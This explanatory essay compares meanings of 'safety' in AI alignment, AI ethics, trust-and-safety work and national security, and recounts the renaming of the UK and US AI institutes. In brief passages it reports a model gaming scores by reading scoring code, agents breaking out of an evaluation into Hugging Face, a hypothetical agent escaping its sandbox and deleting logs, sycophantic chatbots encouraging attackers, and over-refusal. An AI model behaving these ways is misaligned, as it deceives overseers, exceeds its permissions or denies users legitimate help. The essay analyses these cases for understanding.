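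METR's researchers suggest that the rate was much higher on the research tasks because o3 could read the scoring code there. That is plausible, although the tasks also differed in other ways. If they are right, a conventional fix is to hide the scoring code, which a security engineer would have recommended anyway.

The experiment is good evidence that a capable model can pursue a score against its users' known wishes. It is much weaker evidence about extinction risk, since the worst outcome was a misleading test result. The consequences were greater when agents broke out of an OpenAI evaluation and into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, because they affected a company that had nothing to do with the test.

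### What do safety researchers actually study?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the literature to test the popular association between AI safety and extinction. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers, which gave them 2,783 candidate papers. They kept 383 after screening.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that makes a classifier unreliable. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which includes systems that rewrite themselves or resist correction. The few papers directly about existential risk also fell into this type. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that presenting it as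 a project to prevent human extinction could put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method probably favoured this result. They searched for AI terms together with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which match many papers about robust classifiers that have no connection to the community Krueger describes. They did require each paper to state a need for safe AI, but they left out the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and they included preprints (papers released before peer review) only if they found them through other papers. They acknowledge that much alignment research appears on those forums and in preprints.

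*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) examined how people in AI safety build and maintain a community through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers and prize competitions. It found overlapping groups with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Many drew on effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Funding helped the community grow, including grants in 2022 from a fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange went bankrupt that year.

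The two studies are compatible because they describe different people. Peer-reviewed work that uses the vocabulary of safety is mostly about reliability, while a smaller and better-connected community uses "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe. Ahmed and colleagues chose to study only that community, so their findings cannot show what a typical engineer working on robust classifiers believes. But its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so its meaning of the word has more influence than a count of papers would suggest.

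A later study narrows the gap by adding 1,397 papers by AI companies, safety groups and individual researchers to the original 383 (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*). The most common topic became system misspecification, a category that includes poor modelling choices and misleading benchmarks as well as training that goes wrong. So even among groups that say they work on AI safety, much of the research is about fairly ordinary technical problems. However, one person classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and an abstract about benchmarks may not mention its author's concern about extinction.

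### The dispute with AI ethics

AI ethics researchers study discrimination, surveillance, exploitation and similar harms from systems already in use. In a lecture on AI safety, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked that AI ethics and AI alignment are "two communities that despise each other", though he said he was radically oversimplifying.

The ethicists' main complaint is that talk of extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is hurting now, many of whom belong to groups that already face discrimination. They object that equality has to wait until researchers have dealt with risks that may never arrive. Roytburg and Miller (2026) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The Conversation's *What is ‘AI alignment’?* made a similar case in 2023, contrasting alignment research on hypothetical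 future systems with the real harms of current ones.

Alignment researchers can answer that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves some effort, as in the insurance argument. Krueger also rejects the contrast between "short-term" and "long-term" safety because it assumes that existential risk is far away. The claim that alignment is only about hypothetical systems was reasonable in 2023, but it has become much less plausible since METR's results and the Hugging Face break-in. The claim about resources could still be right. Testing it would require knowing whether money for alignment would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination, and we can't learn that by counting papers.

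Critics also doubt that alignment research in practice is mainly about catastrophe. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that the work mostly helps build a product people will pay for. Krueger agrees that alignment techniques made language models into usable products. He adds that racial and gender bias were major targets of early alignment work on these models, which suggests that the two communities sometimes work on the same harms under different names.

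Some engineers, in turn, find the ethicists' recommendations hard to use. A demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" may not tell a programmer what to change in a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It is a fair complaint about some papers, but it assumes that the remedy has to be a change to the model. A right of appeal for people turned down by an automated system is quite specific and requires no change to the model.

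These arguments rest on a disagreement about what causes harm. An employer might train a program to pick applicants who resemble its past hires, most of whom were white men. An alignment researcher could say the objective was wrong because the employer wanted good workers but measured resemblance instead. An ethicist would ask why the employer alone got to choose the objective, and what a rejected applicant can do about it.

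If the employer knew what the program would do and was happy with it, there has been no accident by the definition in *Concrete Problems*, because the designer got the expected result. The applicants are no better off, but the alignment sense of safety does not cover this harm. The engineering sense does not cover it either, because nobody is injured. *What Is AI Safety?* defends a broader definition of the field, as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, which would include it.

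Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, examine the same weakness through real incidents. They took three of the five problems, found a deployed system that fitted each, and looked for what the 2016 categories missed. They conclude that the categories describe many real failures but should also cover the people and organisations around a system. Leveson makes much the same point about engineering.

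The two communities seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations are within one community. That figure probably overstates the separation, because they sorted papers by keywords and found that 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both lists. Conference papers may also be a poor guide to the dispute. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

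Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their sample of safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and found several shared topics, including misleading benchmarks, weak governance and systems that nobody can explain. Ethicists and safety researchers often study these topics with different aims. For ethicists, an explanation of an automated decision is useful if it helps a rejected applicant see what to contest or change. Safety researchers tend to want an explanation that helps developers monitor and control the model, which might be a diagram of the model's internal workings that no applicant could read.

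## What does safety mean to trust-and-safety teams?

Trust-and-safety teams worry about what people will do to each other with a machine, while engineers and alignment researchers mostly worry about what the machine itself will do. Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, define the field as the study of how people abuse the internet to cause real harm, "often using products the way they are designed to work". For example, a messaging app is working as designed when it delivers a message that threatens the recipient's family.

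### From auction fraud to social media

The phrase "trust and safety" caught on through online marketplaces. In a January 1999 press release about its financial results, eBay (1999) quoted its chief executive, Meg Whitman, on "improving the overall level of trust and safety on the site". The release also mentions the company's "trust and safety efforts" in a warning to investors about illegal, fraudulent or infringing goods. Cryst and colleagues cite another 1999 release that introduced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which gave buyers and sellers customer support and easy access to escrow, where a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. Somebody else may have used the phrase before eBay did.

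According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, "trust" at eBay meant trust among users and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping users safe. This mostly meant protecting them from being cheated. In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team that tried to spot fraud before any money changed hands.

Social networks greatly expanded the work of trust-and-safety teams. According to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, almost no technology company had a dedicated team before the early 2000s, and the early work concentrated on nuisances such as spam. Then Myspace, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter let huge numbers of people publish to strangers, and teams had to deal with harassment, extremism and disinformation too. American law left most of the decisions to the companies. Section 230 of the Communications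 Decency Act of 1996 shields services from liability for most of what their users post and lets them moderate it.

The profession organised itself fairly late. In 2017 Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, read a draft of what became FOSTA, a US law against online sex trafficking, and concluded that its drafters did not know how companies moderated content. His *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)* says that it took ten months and more than 100 phone calls to organise a conference where a dozen companies publicly described their operations. Attendees wanted to stay in touch, which led to the creation of the TSPA. *New organizations dedicated to online trust and safety* (Cai, Macgillivray and colleagues, 2020) announced its launch, with Facebook, Google, Twitter and Airbnb among the founding supporters.

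Content moderation gets most of the attention, but the announcement also includes in the field people who handle fraud, police requests, and the engineering behind the rules. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 professionals for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* and note that most people in the field are not content moderators. They also think that "trust and safety" is prevailing over alternatives such as "integrity work", now that an international standard uses it.

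### From a written rule to an appeal

Trust-and-safety work starts with a policy. Most services ban everything illegal plus whatever else they consider harmful or unwanted. The public version may simply ban nudity, while internal guidelines set out which body parts a photo may show, how much of them, and in what context. TSPA's *Policy Development* explains that companies have usually kept these guidelines private, partly because people could use them to get around the rules.

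*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes how services check what users upload. It is based on two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. When a user uploads a photo, software compares it with a database of material the service has already banned and blocks it if there is a match. Otherwise the photo usually goes live within seconds. Programs called classifiers then estimate how likely it is to break a rule, and other users can report it.

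Moderators generally see only the posts that a classifier or a user has flagged. These wait in a queue, which the service can order by severity, by how fast the posts are spreading, or by how likely they are to break the service's rules. If a moderator finds that a post breaks the rules, the service removes it and may suspend the account. It can also show borderline posts to fewer people or cover them with a warning. Some classifiers, especially those for spam, remove posts without human review. Users can usually appeal against a removal, and on some services the person who reported a post can appeal against a decision to leave it up.

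The order of these steps affects safety. If a reported post stays up until a moderator reviews it, the service removes fewer innocent posts by mistake, but more people see the harmful ones. Ofcom concludes that the process limits how often people see banned content but cannot guarantee that they never will.

Large services get so many posts that it is hard to check every one. If a service gets 10 million new posts a day and a moderator needs 30 seconds for each, checking them all would take about 83,000 hours of work a day, or more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Services therefore judge themselves by rates, much as engineers do with valves.

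### How teams measure safety

The simplest measure is the number of removals, which is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a service removes twice as much hate speech as last year, its users may have posted more of it, its classifiers may have improved, or its rule may have become broader.

Facebook also reported its "proactive rate", the share of removed content that its own systems found before anyone reported it. For hate speech this rose from 23.6 per cent to over 97 per cent, but Facebook (2021) warned that the figure does not show what the company is missing. If software finds 97 hateful posts and users report another three, the proactive rate is 97 per cent whether ten or ten thousand others are still up.

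For this reason Facebook called prevalence its most important measure. Meta's *Prevalence* defines it as the share of all views that fall on content that breaks the rules:

prevalence = views of violating content ÷ all views

Nobody can check every view, so reviewers label a sample. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a similar figure for YouTube, the "violative view rate".

Suppose that the service with 10 million posts a day also has one billion views a day. Reviewers check 50,000 views at random and find that 50 were of violating content:

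50 ÷ 50,000 = 0.1 per cent

The sample suggests about a million violating views a day. Because it contains only 50 violations, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.13 per cent. The million views might come from one video that 900,000 people watched and a thousand posts that 100 people each saw. Catching the video early would prevent far more of those views than catching all thousand posts.

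Prevalence counts every view of violating content equally. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) gives a fuller formula, in which total impact is the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. This resembles the engineers' definition of risk as likelihood combined with severity. But Facebook admitted that counting views was much easier than comparing the harm of seeing hate speech with that of seeing graphic violence. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* adds that views are a poor guide to harms such as human trafficking, whose perpetrators avoid attention. Meta's figure also leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, where an adult might well approach a child.

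The threshold is the written policy, so changing the policy changes the measure. When YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, its violative view rate rose slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Users were not necessarily seeing more gambling. Similarly, if a service dropped its rule against insults, insults would no longer count as violations, even if users posted as many as before.

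Prevalence also doesn't measure how often the service removes posts by mistake. For that, teams use precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rules, alongside recall, the share of violating posts that the service caught. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* contrasts such measures with raw counts of posts, blocks and appeals, which cannot show whether moderation decisions were right.

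Suppose 20,000 of the day's 10 million posts break the rules. A cautious classifier catches 70 per cent of them and removes one in 10,000 of the posts that follow the rules. An aggressive one catches 90 per cent and removes one in 1,000 of the posts that follow the rules.

| | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 14,000 | 18,000 |
| Violating posts missed | 6,000 | 2,000 |
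| Innocent posts removed | 998 | 9,980 |
| Recall | 70% | 90% |
| Precision | 93% | 64% |

The aggressive classifier leaves up 99.9 per cent of posts that follow the rules, but more than a third of its removals are mistakes because these posts outnumber violating ones by 499 to 1. At that ratio, even a tiny error rate produces thousands of wrongful removals.

The same arithmetic applies to real services. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve is wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) instead gives wrongful removals as a share of everything people posted, which comes to less than 0.1 per cent. But people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1 per cent of 100 billion is 100 million. Meta's staff and software judge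 these errors against Meta's own rules, so the figures leave out posts removed correctly under a rule that outsiders think is bad.

Engineers also deal with errors in both directions, since a relief valve can open when it shouldn't as well as fail to open when it should. An unneeded opening usually loses the plant's owner some production, whereas a wrongful removal silences someone, and a wrongful ban may cut them off from their customers. Trust-and-safety teams therefore have to count false alarms as harmful, even when accepting more of them would catch more abuse. TSPA suggests, though, that where someone may be in imminent physical danger, several wrongful removals can be worth accepting to avoid missing one real case.

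### Safety by design

Moderation mostly begins after someone has posted something harmful. Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (2019), started work in 2018 on "safety by design", which asks companies to consider users' safety while they develop a product. The approach has three principles: the burden of safety should never fall solely on the user, users should have dignity and autonomy, and companies should be transparent and accountable.

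This can mean small changes. Ofcom mentions features that discourage people from reposting an article after reading only the headline, and settings that hide explicit messages unless the user chooses to see them. The UK has since passed the Online Safety Act, which requires services to assess such risks.

Engineers would find this part of trust and safety the most familiar. ISO/IEC's guide also puts safer design ahead of guards and warnings, and TSPA says practitioners generally assess risk by severity and likelihood. However, the eSafety Commissioner's principles do not set a tolerable level of harm, so a company cannot calculate when it has done enough.

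Howell (2026), in *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World*, questions the whole approach, which she describes as asking platforms to anticipate and eliminate harms before they occur. Carmakers also face driving scenarios they haven't anticipated, but platforms arguably have a harder problem because abusers change their methods once a design gets in their way. The objection is strong if the aim is to eliminate harm, but much weaker against a rule that strangers can't message children by default, because the benefit of that rule is clear without predicting future harms.

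### How moderation entered language models

In 2024, Callegari wrote in *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety* that the trust-and-safety and AI communities had developed somewhat independently. People were already moving between them. For example, Dave Willner, who had run content policy at Facebook, became OpenAI's head of trust and safety in 2022.

Trust-and-safety methods also moved from social networks to chatbots. A chatbot's usage policy, like a social network's community standards, lists prohibited uses. Classifiers can check the user's prompt before the model receives it and the model's answer before the user sees it. Developers also train the model on examples of requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. Callegari treats this as a form of safety by design and gives the example of an AI system that declines a request that could affect children.

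AI developers also adopted many of the platforms' categories of harm. Cryst and colleagues list the field's priorities as child exploitation and intimate images shared without consent, suicide and self-harm, incitement and terrorism, hate speech and harassment, spam and fraud, and misinformation. The moderation tool OpenAI offered to developers in 2022 scored text for hate, self-harm, violence and sexual content, with a separate category for sexual content involving minors. These categories would all have been familiar to a Facebook moderator ten years earlier, and they later shaped many benchmarks for language models.

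Reusing the categories saved developers from starting from nothing, but most conversations with a chatbot, unlike posts on a social network, have no audience. If a user asks for help with a scam and gets it, that user is unlikely to report the answer and no other user sees it, so the company loses user reports, one of the two main ways of detecting abuse.

The user may also be the person in danger. A social network's rule on self-harm largely protects people who might come across a post. A chatbot that applies the same rule by refusing to talk about suicide could leave a suicidal user without help.

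Moderation categories also work best on text that looks harmful by itself. An expert on violent extremism described chatbots that were not built to radicalise anyone but encouraged users who said they wanted to carry out attacks, with replies along the lines of "Follow your dreams." A classifier given only that reply would not flag it. An alignment researcher would probably call the chatbots' encouragement sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

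Over-refusal is the chatbot equivalent of wrongly removing a post, but it is harder to notice. People whose posts are removed can often appeal, and successful appeals give the service a rough idea of its mistakes. Someone who gets an unnecessary refusal may just rephrase the question or give up.

### What generative AI changes for attackers and defenders

The remark about dreams comes from Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*. They brought together 43 experts from companies, universities and civil society for five workshops between March 2024 and January 2025. Each six-hour workshop covered one field: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism. Participants wrote about memorable experiences with generative AI and changes they expected, and discussed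 how attackers might use it. In most workshops, they also wrote an optimistic story set two years in the future. The researchers then looked for common themes in the transcripts, cards and stories.

Experts in all five fields said that generative AI helps attackers work faster, on a larger scale and with less skill. A scammer who once wrote to a few victims by hand can now oversee chatbots that write to many more. The experts also said that defenders could use AI to sort reports, trace criminal networks and spare moderators from the worst images.

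The fields differed in how much they expected AI to change their work. Child-safety teams rely heavily on hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let software recognise images already in a database. This worked because the same several hundred thousand images of abuse kept circulating, but attackers can now keep generating new images that have no hash in the database. Anti-scam experts expected more of the arms race they already had, and election experts thought AI might have only a modest effect because they were already overwhelmed.

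The study is better evidence of what experts worry about than of how much harm AI has caused. Each field was represented by a single group of eight to ten people. Four of the five researchers worked at Google, and the workshops took place in its offices. The finding that AI empowers defenders is also somewhat less reliable because the researchers had asked for stories in which AI successfully reduces harm. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that the study's design may have influenced what participants said, though they think open discussion offset this.

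Some of the optimism has since proved justified. Meta reports that nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent of views on Facebook at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent by mid-2026, and attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But nudity is easier to detect than coded hate speech. One participant feared that once software handled the obvious cases, managers would see moderators puzzling over what might be just a poem and decide that the moderators were unnecessary.

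The experts also complained about safeguards on AI models. A model that avoids every topic involving children stops investigators as well as abusers. Kelley and colleagues warn that such safeguards could push defenders towards the less secure models that attackers already use, which anyone can download and modify. They suggest giving vetted professionals special access.

### Is this kind of safety censorship?

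Critics of trust and safety say that it lets a few companies decide what billions of people may say, under partly secret rules that nobody voted for. They also object to the word "safety", because using it to describe a ban on an opinion makes anyone who disagrees with the ban sound as if they favour harm. Some of this criticism has come from inside the industry. In January 2025 Meta announced steps to allow more speech, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that its systems had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship.

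Practitioners reply that a service without rules also limits speech, because spam buries ordinary posts and harassment drives people away. Much of what they remove, such as fraud and child abuse images, expresses no opinion that anyone needs to hear. They also point to harms that the law doesn't cover. A participant in the Kelley workshops helped a man whose blackmailer had made an AI-generated image of him. The image was legal in the country where it was hosted, and the helpers got it taken down only because it broke the platform's own guidelines.

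The professionals whom Shulruff and Menking interviewed said that they wanted to protect users and online spaces. Many were no doubt sincere, but people rarely tell an interviewer that they are there to protect the company. An earlier study by Denyer Willis, based on 64 interviews, concluded that protecting the company was trust-and-safety professionals' main concern.

The practitioners' reply is convincing for fraud and blackmail, but less so for misinformation or borderline hate speech, where reasonable people disagree about which posts are harmful and a company has to choose. In those cases, the critics' objection to the word "safety" has some merit. ISO/IEC's advice to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" would help here too, because a "rule against insulting religions" is easier to debate than a "safety policy".

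Meta's figures since January 2025 do not settle the dispute. In the third quarter of that year, prevalence stayed level for most kinds of violation, but bullying and harassment rose on Facebook. Meta attributed the rise largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and labelled samples. That may be right, but any content it had newly allowed would no longer count as a violation.

The objection applies somewhat differently to language models. A chatbot that refuses to write an insult has not deleted anybody's post, and its developer can fairly say it is choosing what its own product will write. But people also use chatbots to look things up and to draft their own letters and articles. If a model won't explain an extremist group's beliefs to a student, the student loses access to information, even though the refusal has removed nothing from the internet.

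## What do security agencies mean by safety, and why did AI safety institutes drop the word?

Trust-and-safety teams work against people who misuse a service. Security agencies also assume a deliberate opponent, but they protect a country's people and institutions, and the computer systems that both rely on. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, took this view in February 2025 in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the government was testing AI models for risks to Britons, "their way of life", and the sovereignty and stability that support it.

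*Dichotomies* (Ellis, 2026), a short essay by a cybersecurity specialist, lists three parts AI can play in such risks, as a tool, a target and a threat. A spy could use a model to write malicious code, or steal the model from its developer. An AI agent could also break into a computer without being told to. Security professionals have decades of experience with malicious code and theft, but agents that attack without instructions are new, and they make safety and security much harder to separate.

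### Intention or direction?

One way to distinguish safety from security is that safety deals with accidents and security with deliberate harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows noise has changed the message. But an eavesdropper, Eve, can alter the message and attach a new checksum that fits it. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

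A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a randomly scrambled message will pass Bob's check about once in 4.3 billion times, while Eve's message will pass every time.

In the paper's formal definitions, too, safety covers only unintended harm, and a system is secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car may be safe on ordinary roads but easy to hack, and a medical system may protect patients' records well but still give biased diagnoses.

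These definitions leave a gap. Suppose a terrorist downloads a model that has no safeguards and asks it for help with a pathogen. The harm is intended, so it is not a safety failure, but nobody has attacked the model, so it is not a security failure either. Elsewhere the paper counts deliberate misuse as a security threat, which is sensible but goes beyond its definition of security.

The other way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of harm. Zhao takes this distinction from the researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who define safety as concerning harm that a system does to its environment, and security as concerning harm that the environment does to the system. Zhao says this is not a complete definition. It would treat the terrorist's model as a safety problem, though most governments would call it a security problem.

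| Event | By intention | By direction |
|---|---|---|
| A design error makes a self-driving car brake too late | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies a company's model | Security | Security |
| A terrorist gets a model's help with a pathogen | Security | Safety |
| A flood knocks out a hospital's diagnostic system | Safety | Security |

Few people would call the flood a security breach, so direction alone is too crude a test. The disagreement about the pathogen matters more, because help with biological weapons is one of the main things government testers look for.

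### A model that acts like an adversary

Suppose a developer tells an AI agent to make a program run faster. The agent finds a flaw in the software that confines it, uses the flaw to reach a more powerful computer, and deletes the log entries that recorded this.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* puts misaligned objectives under safety because no person intended the result. The adversaries it lists are hackers, criminals, hostile states and malicious insiders, all of them human. But accidents were separated from attacks because a checksum is useless against someone who can recompute it, and a misaligned agent can recompute it too. Sorting by intention therefore assigns the agent to safety, the field whose tools are least likely to stop it.

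If we sort failures by the direction of harm, the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is the agent, it has harmed the computers around it, which is a safety failure. If the system is the developer's network, a hostile program has attacked it from inside, which is a security failure. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system had harmed its environment, and a security failure for Hugging Face, whose system had been attacked from outside.

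It is more useful to ask whether the cause of the harm adapts to the defence. Telephone line noise and floods do not adapt, but thieves do, and a capable misaligned agent might. If the cause adapts, past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones, and the developer should ask, as security engineers do, what a determined opponent would try next. The comparison with a thief has limits, because a developer can retrain a model, examine its internal workings and run it thousands of times in a simulation, which police cannot do with a thief.

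### When an attack defeats a safety argument

Engineers who work on both safety and security speak of "security-informed safety", with the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Zhao explains that the slogan means a security problem can defeat a safety argument, even one that was sound when written, and not that the two words are synonyms. He cites guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority that a safety case is incomplete if it ignores security.

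His example is a self-driving car. In the safety case, the manufacturer claims that the car has protection against every hazardous scenario its engineers have identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check, which is supposed to confirm that a software update comes from the manufacturer, and installs an update that changes a threshold in the car's perception system.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car brakes when its software estimates at least a 20 per cent chance of a pedestrian ahead. The manufacturer has tested that setting over millions of kilometres. The attacker's update raises the threshold to 90 per cent, so the car drives on towards a pedestrian it has detected with 60 per cent confidence. No part of the car has failed. The test results are still accurate for the original software, but the car no longer runs it.

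The attack could also make many more cars fail at once. If each of 100,000 cars had an independent fault one day in 100,000, about one car would fail each day. A malicious update could disable the brakes on all 100,000 in the same evening.

Zhao worries that Chinese reviewers might miss this, because Chinese engineers translate both "safety" and "security" as 安全 (*anquan*). "Security-informed safety" becomes something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". He argues that if the review documents call everything an "*anquan* problem", reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis is complete, and not ask for a list of likely attackers and their methods, evidence that the signature check works, or controls on suppliers.

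He proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using 安保 (*anbao*) for security. Chinese diplomats already use *anbao* for the protection of people and premises. He rejects another candidate, *anfang*, because it suggests burglar alarms and surveillance cameras. He thinks the most serious objection is that *anquan* is already in the names of laws, standards and university subjects. He would keep those names and have writers of new papers and textbooks add his term beside the official one, to see whether others adopt it.

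The proposal would take little effort and is probably worth trying. But the car example is hypothetical, and Zhao gives no case in which Chinese reviewers made this mistake. English has separate words for safety and security, and people still confuse the two subjects. Comparing Chinese and English safety cases for similar cars would give better evidence by showing which more often leave out attackers.

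Safety and security teams can work together while keeping the two terms separate. Zhao draws on a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which the teams keep their own methods but exchange findings at agreed points. For example, the security team might report that the signature check can fail, and the safety team would know which settings could kill someone if an attacker changed them.

Safety features can also help attackers. Emergency maintenance passwords and remote diagnostic links, for example, can give them a way into a car. Similarly, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* says that making an AI model's workings more transparent helps developers find its errors but may also show attackers where it is weak.

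### How the British institute changed its name

Zhao opens his paper by citing the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as proof that "safety" and "security" are not interchangeable in English. The official documents show that the institute's name and its work are less closely connected than this implies.

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI Safety Summit. According to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI completely.

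The founding plan, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It put both safety and security within the institute's scope and named four priorities for early tests:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, meaning abilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers as well as honest users.
- **Societal impacts**, including biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and harm to privacy.
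- **System safety and security**, chiefly how easily people can get past a model's safeguards.
- **Loss of control**, such as a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

The plan therefore drew on the alignment, moderation and security senses of "safety". The institute would not use its tests to declare any system "safe", and it would have no say over whether a company released a model. An engineer, at least, would expect more from the name than the institute could deliver, because a safety assessment in engineering ends in a judgement about whether the risk is tolerable.

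The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after the AI Action Summit in Paris. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

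But Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on".

This misdescribes the 2023 plan, which included bias and discrimination under one of its four priorities. It could still accurately describe the staff's work if they spent most of their time on weapons, hacking and loss of control. The disclaimer about free speech is odder, because the plan proposed to study disinformation but never to rule on what people may say.

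### How the American institute changed its name

The United States went further in June 2025, when the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name.

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would still test models for national-security risks but focus on "demonstrable" ones, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

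It also acquired several duties that have little to do with safety in any of the four senses. It would be industry's main contact in the government, assess the state of international competition in AI, oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. It would also look for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, which is security work in the most traditional sense.

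The American government later replaced the term "artificial intelligence" as well as "safety". President Trump officially renamed it "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that then extended the wording to the department's emails, speeches, websites and job titles, but not to legal language or historical records.

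By October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. The term is also confusing because American officials now use it for AI in general, while alignment researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people.

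### A new mandate or a new label?

Some observers saw the British name change as a retreat from safety. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* concluded that the institute would stop focusing on bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime. Kyle said the new name reflected work the institute was already doing. The official texts from 2023 and 2025 support a different conclusion for each country.

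| Risk | UK plan, 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Priority | Priority | Priority |
| Loss of human control | Priority | Kept | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Priority | Outside the focus | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not a listed priority | Priority, with a new team | Not mentioned |
| Adversaries' AI systems | Not a listed priority | Tests models from any country | Priority |

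Loss of control remained a concern in Britain after the institute dropped "safety" from its name. In his Munich speech, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he also said losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how it could happen. Kyle (2025) repeated to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

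The institute's later work fits this. Its first grants under the new name offered up to £200,000 for research that included oversight and control of AI systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published an evaluation of whether models would sabotage AI safety research and, a day later, a paper on reducing sycophancy. Alignment researchers would recognise both topics, and the institute still uses "AI safety" to describe the research that a model might sabotage.

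Even some of the earlier work on societal impacts continued. The 2023 plan had listed manipulation and persuasion under that heading, and the AI Security Institute has since published in *Science* large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people.

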